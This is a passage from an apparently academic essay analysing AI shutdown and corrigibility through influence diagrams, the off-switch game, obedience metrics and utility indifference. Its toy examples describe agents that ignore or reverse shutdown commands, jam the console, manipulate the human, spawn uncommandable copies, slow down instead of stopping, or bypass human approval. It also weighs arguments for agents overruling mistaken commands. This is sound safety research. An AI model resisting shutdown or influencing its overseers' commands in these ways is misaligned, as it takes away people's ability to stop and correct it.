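where C is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if these overrides came at random, like lightning. The other term is larger when the robot is more uncertain and when the human's approval depends more strongly on how good the action is. Their example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's use of a big red button would have little to do with how well the car was driving. Δ is negative, and few people would want it otherwise.

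Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, extend the analysis to a long series of orders. At each step, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The reward is a weighted sum of the action's features, and only the human knows the weights. The optimal robot estimates the weights from all the orders so far, then picks the action with the highest estimated reward. They prove that this robot follows every order if and only if the human is rational. If the human isn't, the robot's expected reward is never lower than that of a robot that always obeys.

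As the robot's estimate converges on the true weights, it comes to obey only the orders that are optimal. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features, its obedience fell steadily as it learned. More irrational humans gave it noisier evidence, so it learned more slowly, but it eventually gained more by overruling them.

### When the agent's model is wrong

These results assume that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when it doesn't.

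In his scenario, the human's values depend on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Only the human knows its value. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10 per cent of cases, the programmers have made a sign error, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It doesn't know that its reward function might be wrong.

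The faulty robot expects either 2 or 54 from the risky action. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In 5 per cent of all cases the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the human's expected payoff by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, because no outcome is worth more than 2 to the human, so no strategy gives the human a positive expected payoff.

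Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before it does any harm. The faulty robot ignores the order. It believes that continuing is worth at least 2 for either value of θ, so it concludes that the order must be a mistake, since its model of the human includes occasional mistakes.

The graphical test doesn't detect this problem. In the faulty robot's model, θ still affects both the command and the reward, so the command is still requisite. But stopping isn't best for any value of θ, so the command can't change the robot's decision.

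If the programmers hard-code the robot to stop on command, the human can do much better. The human orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one. The payoff is 1 in the 90 per cent of cases where the robot works properly and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average. The benefit disappears if the robot can take a route where the human cannot stop it.

A little doubt about the reward function would also have helped. Suppose the faulty robot gave a 1 per cent chance to the correct function, and expected a mistaken shutdown command 1 time in 200. It would initially assign a probability of 0.5 per cent to the correct function with θ = 1. After "shut down", this would rise to about 50 per cent, because the command would otherwise have to be a mistake. Continuing would then be worth about −11, so the robot would stop.

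However, this works only because the robot is uncertain about the thing that went wrong. Carey points out that the error might instead be in the prior or in how the robot classifies actions. He argues that a robot would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all those possibilities is intractable.

Milli and colleagues consider a milder error, where the robot's model leaves out some of the features the human cares about. This robot obeys less than it should and can do worse than one that always obeys. A robot whose model includes irrelevant features errs towards obedience, so they recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also propose a trial period in which the robot obeys every order and checks whether the orders fit its model. If they don't, the robot keeps obeying every order.

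Carey objects that some errors would pass this check. Suppose the robot's model treats a better action and a worse one as the same. When the human repeatedly orders the better action, the robot's predictions look perfect, so it ends the trial period and starts choosing for itself. It might then perform the worse action every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot could ignore shutdown commands forever.

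### When the agent can find out for itself

The incentive can also disappear even when nothing is wrong with the human or the model. A robot that observes L does not need the command, because knowing L blocks the fork H ← L → U. The extra arrow L → D creates another path, H → D ← L → U, with a collider at D. Knowing D opens the collider, but knowing L blocks this path too. The command is therefore not requisite, and no model with this diagram has a response incentive on the command, however reliable the human is and however much is at stake.

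Usually an agent would learn about L less directly, perhaps from a sensor that is sometimes wrong. It then doesn't know L for certain, so the fork stays open and the command remains requisite. We need numbers to see how much the command still matters.

In the earlier case, where 10 per cent of tasks are harmful and the human is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds of harm after "shut down" are even. Continuing gains 10 if the task is harmless and loses 50 if it is harmful, so the robot should stop if the odds of harm are higher than 1 to 5. If the robot also has a sensor that is right with probability r and whose errors are independent of the human's, a reading of "fine" multiplies the odds by (1 − r)/r. When r is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent, the odds fall below 1 to 5 and the robot continues despite the command.

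A sensor can therefore override the human even when it is less reliable, because the low base rate of harm already favours continuing. The command still has a response incentive at this point, since the robot obeys the human when the sensor reads "harmful". Once the sensor is right more than about 94 per cent of the time (81/86), the robot always follows the sensor, and the command no longer has a response incentive.

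Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their game, the robot can learn about U_a only from the human's use of the off switch. They write that if the robot had another source of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. Past orders can also be such a source, which is why the robot studied by Milli and colleagues became less obedient as it learned.

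### When the human and the agent know different things

The human in the off-switch game knows everything relevant that the robot knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues remove this assumption. A human and an AI assistant each observe part of the situation. The assistant then acts, waits for the human's decision or switches itself off, as in the original game. The human is rational, and both players share a payoff and know how the game works. Garber and colleagues look for the pair of policies with the highest expected payoff.

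In one example, the human wants to delete some files. The human's operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the human knows which. The assistant writes code that is legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

| Human's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
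| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, a human with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A human with version 2.0 should agree, so the expected payoff is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But the assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking and waiting only if the code is modern. This raises the expected payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the best possible. The assistant bypasses a rational human whose goals it shares, because a human with version 1.0 would refuse legacy code, not knowing that it was safe.

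Always waiting is optimal for the assistant when its observations are redundant, meaning that they add nothing about the situation to what the human has observed. If instead the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, the assistant never needs to wait. This second case corresponds to the non-requisite command in the influence diagram.

Garber and colleagues show that between these extremes, the assistant can defer less as the human learns more, contrary to what one might expect. In a variant of the file example, the system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 and the code is type A or type B, with all six combinations equally likely.

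| Human's system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only the first digit of the version, the best plan is for the assistant always to wait and for the human to agree only on version 2.0, which gives an expected payoff of 1. If the human sees the full version number, the human should also agree on version 1.1, but still refuse on version 1.0 to avoid the −5. The assistant should then run type A code without asking and wait only with type B. This raises the expected payoff to 4/3, compared with 7/6 if the assistant still always waited. Because the human knows more, the two can divide the decisions better, and the assistant waits less often.

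Taking information away from the assistant can also backfire by making it act alone more often. The full version of the paper, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), describes a bug-fixing assistant that can tell whether a program has few, some or many bugs. It acts alone only if there are many. If it can no longer tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases.

More communication can also make the assistant wait less often. If the assistant can tell the human everything it has observed, always waiting is optimal. But if it can send only a limited set of messages, adding one more can change its best policy from always waiting to almost never waiting. When both sides play optimally, more information or communication never lowers the expected payoff. It can do so if the human ignores what the assistant's decision to wait implies, and the assistant may then prefer a less informed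 human.

These examples are deliberately small, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also ask why anyone should object to an assistant that avoids shutdown for the human's benefit, and answer that the shared payoff may not capture everything the human cares about.

### Should an agent ignore mistaken commands?

Defenders of value learning can reply that an agent with a correct model disobeys only when the evidence is against the command. It may be wrong in a particular case, but Milli and colleagues prove that it does at least as well on average as an agent that always obeys. On this view, losing the response incentive does no harm. The toddler's car should ignore the button, and a robot that knows what the human wants doesn't need instructions.

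Carey doesn't dispute the theorem, but he argues that a shutdown command is for cases where all other assurances have failed, when there is little reason to trust the agent's judgement that the human is mistaken. In his scenario, only 10 per cent of robots are faulty. But if the human orders the safe action and commands shutdown only when the robot disobeys, every shutdown command goes to a faulty robot. An average over all commands can hide this, because the commands that matter most for safety are concentrated in cases where the model is wrong.

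I expect the defence to hold for everyday instructions, but Carey's reply is convincing for emergency shutdown. He wants shutdown to depend on a small, simple module that programmers can verify and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. He thinks designers could probably build this into a CIRL agent, so he is arguing only against relying on value learning alone. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

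### Putting obedience into the objective

Designers can also create an incentive to follow commands by making obedience part of the agent's objective. For example, they might subtract a penalty k from the robot's utility whenever it continues after hearing "shut down". In the diagram, this adds an arrow from H to U.

The path H → U has no intermediate node, so nothing the robot observes can block it. The command therefore stays requisite even if the robot observes L directly or the human is a toddler. But a requisite command only makes a response incentive possible, and the penalty k must also be large enough. If the robot can see that a task is fine, continuing is worth 10, so it stops on command only if k is more than 10. Carey's faulty robot thinks continuing is equally likely to be worth 2 or 54, which averages 28, so k would need to be more than 28. Designers have to set the penalty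 without knowing how much the robot might overestimate the value of continuing.

The objective also has to depend on the command itself. Carey considers giving the robot a large reward for shutting down, whether or not anyone has told it to. Both the faulty robot and the working one then shut down, and the human gets nothing from either. A penalty for continuing after "shut down" avoids this because it leaves the robot free to work until the human gives the command. But if the robot can act before then, the penalty also gives it a reason to stop the human from giving the command.

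## Why responding is not the same as obeying

An overseer who says "shut down" wants the robot to stop, every time. Carey and Everitt call this property obedience and define it as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1,

where S = 0 means that the system and any agents it has created have actually stopped. A response incentive guarantees much less. It means that, under every optimal policy, some change to the command would change the agent's decision in some case. When Carey discusses response incentives in his thesis, he says that safe shutdown requires a system to respond to *any* shutdown instruction. But his definition of the incentive only requires "some", and a robot can satisfy it without ever stopping on command.

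### A robot that does the opposite

In the usual mix of tasks, 10 per cent are harmful. Continuing is worth +10 on a harmless task and −50 on a harmful one, and stopping is worth 0. Suppose the robot believes the human's commands are right only 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because someone wired the two buttons the wrong way round.

"Carry on" now indicates a higher risk of harm than "shut down". The human wrongly says "carry on" for the 9 per cent of all tasks that are harmful, and correctly says it for another 9 per cent that are harmless. After "carry on", the probability of harm is therefore 50 per cent, and the expected value of continuing is −20. After "shut down", the probability of harm is just over 1 per cent, and the expected value of continuing is about 9.3. Every optimal policy therefore continues after "shut down" and stops after "carry on".

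The robot expects a utility of 7.6 with the command and 4 without it, as it did when the human was right 90 per cent of the time. The response incentive is present, but the probability that the robot stops when somebody sets the command to "shut down" has fallen from 1 to 0.

We can see where the switch happens by writing the expected utility of each policy in terms of q, the probability that a command is right:

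- obey the command: 14q − 5
- always continue: 4
- always stop: 0
- do the opposite of the command: 9 − 14q

Comparing these gives the two thresholds from the previous section, 5/14 and 9/14.

| Probability that a command is right | Optimal behaviour | Response incentive on the command? | Probability of stopping under do(H = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5/14 (about 36%) | Do the opposite | Yes | 0 |
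| Between 5/14 and 9/14 | Always continue | No | 0 |
| Above 9/14 (about 64%) | Obey | Yes | 1 |

The two outer ranges are equally wide, so for half of the accuracies that produce a response incentive, the robot disobeys every shutdown command.

No refinement of the graphical test could fix this. Suppose we swap the names of the two commands, so that "shut down" becomes "carry on" and vice versa. The diagram, the value of the command to the robot and the presence of a response incentive all stay the same, because none of them depends on what the values of H are called. But obedience does depend on the names, because it concerns how the robot responds to one particular value, "shut down".

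The robot's belief about the human might also be mistaken. If the human is actually right 90 per cent of the time, the robot that does the opposite expects 7.6 but gets −3.6.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which the agent causes the reversal itself. Their chatbot talks to a person who is equally likely to want the conversation or not. A wanted conversation is worth +1 to the person, an unwanted one −1, and stopping 0. The chatbot could obey without manipulating the person. Or it could first manipulate the person into always saying the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they say. Both policies give the person the right outcome every time, with an expected utility of 1/2, the highest possible. But under the second policy, setting the command to "shut down" makes the chatbot continue.

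### Rare, partial and ineffective responses

A robot that responds in the right direction may still respond very rarely. Suppose that each task has a label the robot can read, which is "routine" for 999 tasks in 1,000 and "new" for the rest. One per cent of routine tasks and 10 per cent of new ones are harmful, and the human is right 90 per cent of the time. As in the earlier examples, the robot ignores the human on routine tasks and obeys on new ones. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the command, and the response incentive is present, but the robot obeys only 1 in 1,000 shutdown commands if they are issued at random.

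A robot can also respond to a shutdown command without stopping. Suppose the original robot has a third option, working slowly, which is worth +8 on a fine task and −5 on a harmful one. When the human who is right 90 per cent of the time says "shut down", the task is equally likely to be fine or harmful, so working slowly is worth 0.5 × 8 − 0.5 × 5 = 1.5, while stopping is worth 0. After "carry on", full speed is still best. The robot therefore slows down whenever the human tells it to stop, but never stops. This counts as a response under the definition because the command changed the robot's decision.

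Delay is a harder case because whether it counts as obedience depends on when we check. If the robot finishes its current task and then switches itself off, S is 1 a minute after the command and 0 by the evening. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) counts an agent as not resisting as long as it eventually reaches a shutdown state, even if it resists for a while or improperly influences the decision to shut it down. The paper acknowledges that this definition is lenient and points to Carey and Everitt's stricter conditions as a remedy. But those conditions also need a deadline. If finishing the task is what does the harm, checking S in the evening would count the robot as obedient even though it stopped too late to prevent that harm.

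Finally, the agent can decide to shut down and still fail to do so. The response incentive concerns D, the agent's decision, while obedience depends on S, whether it actually shuts down. The robot diagram treats D and S as the same, but Carey and Everitt separate them to model an agent that can no longer shut down, for example because it has built other agents that won't. Suppose the robot has a copy that does half the work and can't receive commands. Each machine's work is worth half as much as before, +5 or −25. The robot still does best to stop its own half on command, so it still has a response incentive. But the copy keeps running, so S is never 0.

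It can be difficult to say what S should be. Carey and Everitt point out that unplugging a simple system works, but could be dangerous if the system is running an electricity network, and useless if it has passed its work on to other agents. They would like shutdown to mean that the agent stops influencing the world and hands control back responsibly. Handing over a power grid in an orderly way takes longer than stopping immediately, so a designer has to decide how much delay the handover justifies.

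### Reacting to the danger instead of the command

An agent can look obedient because it reacts to the same thing as the human. Suppose the human is never wrong and the robot can see for itself whether a task is harmful. If the task is harmful, the human says "shut down" and the robot stops; otherwise, the human says "carry on" and the robot continues. In the logs, the robot's actions would match every command.

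But the robot isn't using the command at all. Its decision responds to L, the state of the task, and, as the previous section showed, there can be no response incentive on H. If somebody sets the command to "shut down" regardless of the task, the robot stops only when the task happens to be harmful, in 10 per cent of cases:

- P(S = 0 | H = 0) = 1
- P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 0.1

The logs do establish that the agent is what Carey and Everitt call obedient *on distribution*, meaning that it never keeps running when the human commands shutdown, P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. This condition covers only the commands that people actually give, in the situations where they give them. If the human never commands shutdown, every agent satisfies the condition, including one that would ignore the command.

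The difference matters when the human wants to stop the robot for a reason the robot can't see. The human might have learned that the robot's idea of harm is wrong, or might have a reason unrelated to the task. A robot that responds only to what it sees will then carry on, even if it has complied perfectly for years.

### Obeying without responding

A robot can also be obedient without a response incentive. If 70 per cent of tasks are harmful and the human is right 90 per cent of the time, continuing after "carry on" loses more than it gains, so the robot stops regardless of what the human says. It is perfectly obedient, since it always stops when the command is "shut down", but there is no response incentive. A robot with a broken receiver is also obedient if the human's command cuts off its power directly, without the robot deciding anything.

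If the robot's decision determines whether it shuts down, so that S = D, an obedient policy still responds to the command unless it always stops. Take any obedient policy that continues in at least one case with positive probability. If somebody sets the command to "shut down" in that case, the robot must stop. Its decision has changed, so the policy responds to the command.

This is why the graphical test is still useful. If the minimal reduction has no directed path from the command to the decision, some optimal policy ignores the command. Unless always stopping is optimal, that policy sometimes continues, and it would continue in the same cases if the command were "shut down". The policy is then optimal but disobedient, so a designer who wants the robot's objective to ensure obedience can reject the design from the diagram alone.

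Carey shows that this negative result also holds for agents that make several decisions. The question is less clear-cut for these agents because an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. In his example of a two-digit combination lock, getting the second digit right is worthwhile only if the first is right.

The same thing can happen with shutdown. Suppose that before the human speaks, the robot can run an inspection that reveals whether the task is harmful but lowers its utility by a fixed amount. Its expected utility is 9 minus that amount with the inspection and 7.6 without it, so it inspects if the amount is below 1.4. If the amount is 2, the robot skips the inspection and needs the human, but if it is 1, the robot inspects the task and can then ignore the human. At exactly 1.4, both plans are optimal, but only skipping the inspection leaves the robot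 with an incentive to respond.

Carey therefore distinguishes four versions of an incentive at a given decision. The incentive may be present under every policy for the other decisions, under every optimal policy, under at least one optimal policy, or under at least one policy. If a diagram passes the ordinary test with the other decisions treated as chance events, all four are ruled out. The diagram with the inspection doesn't pass, because the command would be useful if the robot skipped the inspection. So the diagram admits a response incentive even if the inspection costs 1, in which case the robot will inspect the task and won't need the command.

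### Measuring how well the command works

A yes-or-no criterion leaves out too much, so it is natural to look for a number. There are three obvious candidates.

The first is the probability in the definition of obedience, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)), without the requirement that it equal 1. Another is the average effect of the command on shutdown:

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) − P(S = 0 | do(H = 1)).

This is 1 if the system always stops on "shut down" and never stops on "carry on", and −1 if it always does the reverse. The last candidate is the value of information, the amount by which the command raises the agent's best expected utility.

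The table applies all three to the robots above and to one more. That robot works with a human who is equally likely to be attentive and always right or careless and always wrong, and it can see which. It obeys the human if they are attentive and does the opposite of what they say if they are careless, so it always gets the task right.

| Robot | Response incentive on the command? | Probability of stopping under do(H = 0) | Average effect on shutdown | Value of the command to the robot |
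|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human is right 90% of the time | Yes | 1 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Human is right 10% of the time | Yes | 0 | −1 | 3.6 |
| Obeys only on new tasks | Yes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0036 |
| Slows down instead of stopping | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |
| Stops, but its copy keeps running | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Sees the task directly | No | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stops | No | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Human is visibly attentive or careless | Yes | 0.5 | 0 | 5 |

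The value of information is the worst guide to obedience. It is highest for the last robot, which ignores half of all shutdown commands, and it can't distinguish the robot that obeys from the one that does the opposite. It does identify the robot that obeys only on new tasks, since a command that is rarely useful is worth little on average. It also indicates how much effort the agent would make to hear the command, but an agent may be eager to hear a command that it doesn't intend to follow.

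The probability of stopping under do(H = 0) detects every failure in the table except the robot that always stops, which gets a perfect score because it is safe, even though it is useless. The average effect detects that failure, but it can miss a robot's response to the command. It is 0 for the last robot, even though the command changes that robot's decision in every case, because the cases where the robot obeys and the cases where it does the opposite cancel out.

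A low average effect isn't always bad, either. A robot that stops on every shutdown command, and also stops by itself when it sees that a task is harmful, has an average effect of 0.9. The effect is 0.1 below the maximum because the robot abandons harmful tasks even when told to carry on, and most overseers would be happy with that. So the probability of stopping under do(H = 0) is the best measure of safety, and the average effect is a useful second check on whether the robot stops because of the command.

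A tester can estimate both by experiment, planting "shut down" on some randomly chosen tasks and "carry on" on others, then counting how often the system stops. Carey explains that a response incentive is harder to measure because it compares what the agent does with what it would have done in the same case under a different command, and no experiment can run the same case both ways. The last robot, for example, stops on half of the planted "shut down" commands and half of the planted "carry on" commands. A robot that ignored the human and tossed a coin would produce the same results, unless the tester also recorded whether the human was attentive. Carey concludes that measuring the strength of these incentives from realistic data will require either extra independence assumptions or new definitions.

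But experiments can't establish that the probability is exactly 1. A robot that disobeys 1 per cent of planted commands has about a 5 per cent chance of obeying 300 in a row. The tester would need about 3,000 commands to have the same chance of catching a robot that disobeys 1 in 1,000.

Carey accepts that his criteria leave this gap. He writes that much of the behaviour we care about may depend on precisely how one variable responds to another, and that this became apparent in the work on obedience and its companion conditions. He advises starting from a safety problem, such as keeping a system controllable, and using incentive concepts where they help. The robots in the table illustrate his general point, but their numbers do not come from him.

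Every measure in the table is also an average over tasks, so it doesn't show where the failures occur. If a tenth of the tasks are harmful, a robot that disobeys shutdown commands on exactly those tasks scores 0.9, the same as a robot that disobeys a tenth of commands at random, even though the command never stops the first robot from doing harm. This suggests measuring obedience separately where shutdown matters most.

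### Which commands should an agent obey?

Thorstad starts from the philosopher Elliott Thornley's formulation, which requires an agent to shut down whenever somebody presses its shutdown button. He instead requires an agent to shut down on command in specified circumstances C, because different behaviour may be desirable in different circumstances. Since he is interested in arguments about existential risk, he takes C to be the situations in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. An agent that refuses to abandon a list of maths problems doesn't violate this requirement.

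Thorstad also thinks an agent is more likely to comply in those circumstances than we would expect from theorems about shutdown resistance. His dog would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but he prefers to drop it once Thorstad asks him to. Similarly, an agent that would rather keep running may prefer to stop once a human has told it to. The command is a warning that continuing may be disastrous, and an agent that respects human preferences has a further reason not to defy it.

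The robot example supports the first of these points. If 1 per cent of tasks are harmful and the human is right 90 per cent of the time, the odds are still 11 to 1 that the task is fine when the human commands a shutdown. The robot ignores the command if the harm is worth −50, but stops if it is worse than −110. Even an unreliable human could therefore stop the robot from causing a catastrophe, but only if the robot's utility function counts the catastrophe as a loss. The faulty robot in Carey's 2017 paper rated the harmful action as the best one available, so raising the stakes would make things worse.

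Tying obedience to circumstances has a further problem. If C is the set of cases where the task is harmful, the robot that sees the task directly meets the requirement even though it ignores the human, because it stops on every harmful task. If it sees the task imperfectly, it will fail in exactly the cases where the human could have helped.

Suppose the robot's sensor is right 99 per cent of the time, while the human is right 90 per cent of the time and makes independent mistakes. With 10 per cent of tasks harmful and the usual payoffs, the optimal policy is to follow the sensor and ignore the human. A compliant robot, by contrast, stops if either the sensor reads "harmful" or the human says "shut down".

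| | Follows the sensor | Also stops on every shutdown command |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks that go ahead | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Fine tasks that go ahead | 99% | 89.1% |
| Expected utility if harm is worth −50 | 8.86 | 8.01 |
| Expected utility if harm is really worth −5,000 | 3.91 | 7.52 |

If the robot's objective is right, complying lowers its performance by about 0.85 per task, because the human stops a lot of good work. Thorstad calls a loss of performance for the sake of safety a "safety tax", and he worries that designers will accept too much of it if they exaggerate the danger. But if the robot underestimates the harm by a factor of more than about 20, the compliant robot does better.

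Thorstad's example of a heavy tax is a training method that makes agents indifferent between longer and shorter runs, so that they have no reason to prolong their own operation. In a small grid world where pressing a button buys three more moves and a second coin, such an agent presses it only about half the time, however many coins the extra moves would bring. The agent therefore misses out on coins even when nobody wants it to stop. By contrast, obeying every shutdown command causes a loss only when a human gives a mistaken command, so overseers can reduce the loss by making fewer such mistakes.

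Carey and Everitt defend the strict requirement on other grounds. If an agent disobeys even occasionally, or only in situations that don't normally arise, there are possible worlds in which the human is worse off because they couldn't control it. The loss has no upper limit, because the task could be arbitrarily bad when the agent disobeys. An agent that obeys only in certain circumstances also loses the advantage of Carey's small, verified shutdown module, because it must first work out whether it is in those circumstances, which relies on its reward function and prior beliefs being right.

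Unconditional obedience is also easier to test. A tester can issue a shutdown command during any ordinary task and check whether the agent obeys. Testing whether an agent obeys when its actions would lead to catastrophe would require creating such a situation or a convincing imitation of one.

Nobody in this debate thinks an agent should do whatever anyone tells it. Carey and Everitt say that users sometimes make unreasonable or harmful demands, and that designers then have to limit the users' control. A command to stop is less open to abuse than a command to act, but stopping can also do harm, as in the electricity network example. Similarly, the toddler in the self-driving car shouldn't be able to strand it on the motorway.

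These cases show that circumstances matter, but not that the agent should judge them. Designers can decide in advance whose commands count, so that the toddler's button isn't connected to anything. They can also define shutdown as a safe handover, so that the car pulls over before it stops and the network's operators take control before the system switches off. Within those limits, unconditional compliance seems the better requirement for an emergency command. Thorstad's version is better suited to his purpose of deciding how much we should worry about evidence of shutdown resistance. A model that won't abandon its maths homework has failed the strict requirement, but we can infer little from that alone about what it would do in a catastrophe.

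## Incentives to influence the command

If a robot is certain to obey, the human's command determines how much utility it gets. A robot that can act before the human speaks therefore has a reason to affect what the human says.

We can represent this by adding an earlier decision, D1, to the robot diagram and calling the later choice between continuing and stopping D2. Carey and Everitt build their general shutdown problem around the path

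D1 → H → D2 → S → U,

where S is whether the system has actually stopped. D1 stands for everything the agent does before the command, such as steering a conversation or explaining a plan. It can also affect S directly, for example if the agent builds a copy of itself that can't receive commands. The state of the task, L, still affects both the command and the utility.

### What a robot gains by changing the command

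This example uses the usual human, who is right 90 per cent of the time, and the usual tasks, of which 10 per cent are harmful. The robot always obeys. Before the human speaks, it can do nothing, explain the task so clearly that the human makes no mistakes, or jam the console so that every command comes out as "carry on". None of these options carries a penalty.

One robot shares the human's goals, so it gets +10 for continuing a harmless task and −50 for continuing a harmful one. A second robot gets +10 for continuing any task, harmful or not, and obeys only because its designers hard-coded it to. Both robots get 0 for stopping.

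| Earlier action | How often the command is "shut down" | Utility of the robot that shares the human's goals | Utility of the robot rewarded for running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18% | 7.6 | 8.2 |
| Explain the task | 10% | **9** | 9 |
| Jam the console | 0% | 4 | **10** |

The first robot does best by making the commands more accurate, while the second does best by blocking them. The second robot would still rather explain than do nothing, because a human who makes no mistakes stops fewer tasks that are fine. If the console were impossible to jam, both robots would explain, so an overseer couldn't tell them apart by their helpful explanations.

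### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt and colleagues (2021) formalised this kind of stake in a variable as an instrumental control incentive, which the 2020 paper by Carey, Langlois and colleagues had called a control incentive. The definition is for a single decision, so we hold the robot's later rule fixed at "obey" and treat D2 as an ordinary node. We then make a comparison in three steps:

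1. Work out what the command would have been if the robot had chosen some other earlier action, d. Call this H_d.
2. Go back to the robot's optimal policy and leave its earlier action in place, but replace the command with H_d.
3. Check whether the expected utility has changed.

There is an instrumental control incentive on the command if it has changed under every optimal policy π*:

E^π*[U_{H_d} | pa] ≠ E^π*[U | pa],

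where pa is whatever the agent has observed when it makes the earlier decision. The term U_{H_d} is a nested counterfactual, because it puts the result of one hypothetical (the command after action d) into another (the utility if the command were that).

The robot that shares the human's goals explains the task and has an expected utility of 9, which falls to 7.6 if we give it the commands it would have received after doing nothing. The robot rewarded for running jams the console and has an expected utility of 10, which the same replacement lowers to 8.2. Both robots have the incentive because the definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ. Like the response incentive, it has no direction. Designers can tell from it that influencing the command affects the robot's expected utility, but not whether the robot will inform the human or silence them.

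An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable only if it can influence the variable and has something to gain from doing so. Carey contrasts this with the value of control, an older concept from decision analysis that requires only the potential gain. A robot that cannot act before the human gives a command might do better with a different command, but it has no instrumental control incentive on the command.

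The graphical test is simpler than the one for response incentives. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through X. Without such a path, either the decision can't affect X or X can't affect the utility, so replacing X with the value it would have had after another decision doesn't change the utility. With one, we can build a model in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and every variable along the path copies the one before it. The only optimal choice is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but the utility falls to 0 if X takes the value it would have had after 0.

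The path D1 → H → D2 → S → U passes the test. Designers could break it after H by building a robot that ignores commands. Such a robot would have no reason to interfere with commands, but a command couldn't shut it down either. The only other place to break the path is between D1 and H. Designers could do this physically, by keeping the human and the console out of the robot's reach, or they could change the objective so that the robot gains nothing from influencing the command.

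### Intent and side effects

An instrumental control incentive doesn't establish why an agent acted as it did. Suppose explaining the task takes time worth 2, but it improves the human's commands, which is worth 1.4, and the human responds with advice worth 3. The robot expects 7.6 − 2 + 1.4 + 3 = 10 from explaining and 7.6 from staying quiet, so it explains. It would explain even if the commands didn't improve, because the advice is worth more than the time.

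Carey gives two tests for intent, and the commands fail both, so the robot did not explain in order to change them. The first test is whether staying quiet would have been at least as good as explaining if the robot had been guaranteed the better commands anyway. It would have been worse, worth 9 rather than 10. The second is whether explaining would have been no better than staying quiet without any effect on the commands. It would still have been better, with an expected value of 8.6. The advice passes both tests, because staying quiet would have been worth 10.6 with guaranteed advice, and explaining would have been worth only 7 without the advice. When no single variable passes, Carey looks for the smallest sets of variables that do, but here the advice passes by itself.

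So the robot intends to get advice and doesn't intend to change the commands, even though it has an instrumental control incentive on them (8.6 ≠ 10). *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns the reasons an agent chose its policy, while the incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable. Intent also depends on the agent's beliefs, which may be wrong. The graphical test is the same for both, so a diagram that rules out the incentive also rules out the intent.

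Neither concept covers side effects. Suppose a robot with no receiver runs a loud machine, and the noise makes the human mishear reports and give the wrong commands. The commands don't affect this robot's utility, so it has neither an incentive nor an intent to change them, but it changes them anyway. Carey calls this an impact incentive. To define one, we choose a baseline policy, a way of measuring distance and a threshold. There is an impact incentive on a variable if every optimal policy, in at least one case, moves the variable further from its baseline value than the threshold. The diagram admits an impact incentive if both the variable and some utility node are downstream of the decision, whether or not any path to the utility runs through the variable.

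### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed removing an agent's incentive to influence the command by compensating it for being shut down. Soares and colleagues develop this idea, called utility indifference, using two utility functions. The normal function, U_N, describes the agent's task, but the designers don't fully trust that description. The shutdown function, U_S, rewards shutting down properly. The agent maximises U_N after "carry on" and U_S after "shut down".

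A fixed reward for shutting down is hard to set correctly. Suppose the robot rewarded for running can give up 1 unit of utility either to lower the chance of a shutdown command from 18 to 2 per cent or to raise it to 98 per cent by provoking the human. It loses this unit only if it goes on to run.

| Payment for shutting down | Do nothing | Block commands | Provoke commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2 | **8.82** | 0.18 |
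| 10 | **10** | 9.02 | 9.98 |
| 20 | 11.8 | 9.22 | **19.78** |

If the reward for shutting down is too low, the robot prevents shutdown, and if it is too high, the robot seeks it. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that can't press its own shutdown button might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it. In this example, the robot has no incentive to interfere when the reward is between about 3.9 and 10.0, but only because interfering carries a penalty. As that penalty falls towards zero, the range shrinks to a single value, 10.

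That value also changes as the agent's prospects do. If the robot finds a way to make each task worth 30, a payment of 10 is suddenly too low, and it starts blocking commands. The payment therefore has to depend on what the agent has done so far. In the notation used here, Soares and colleagues set it to

f(d1) = E[U_N | H = 1; d1] − E[U_S | H = 0; d1].

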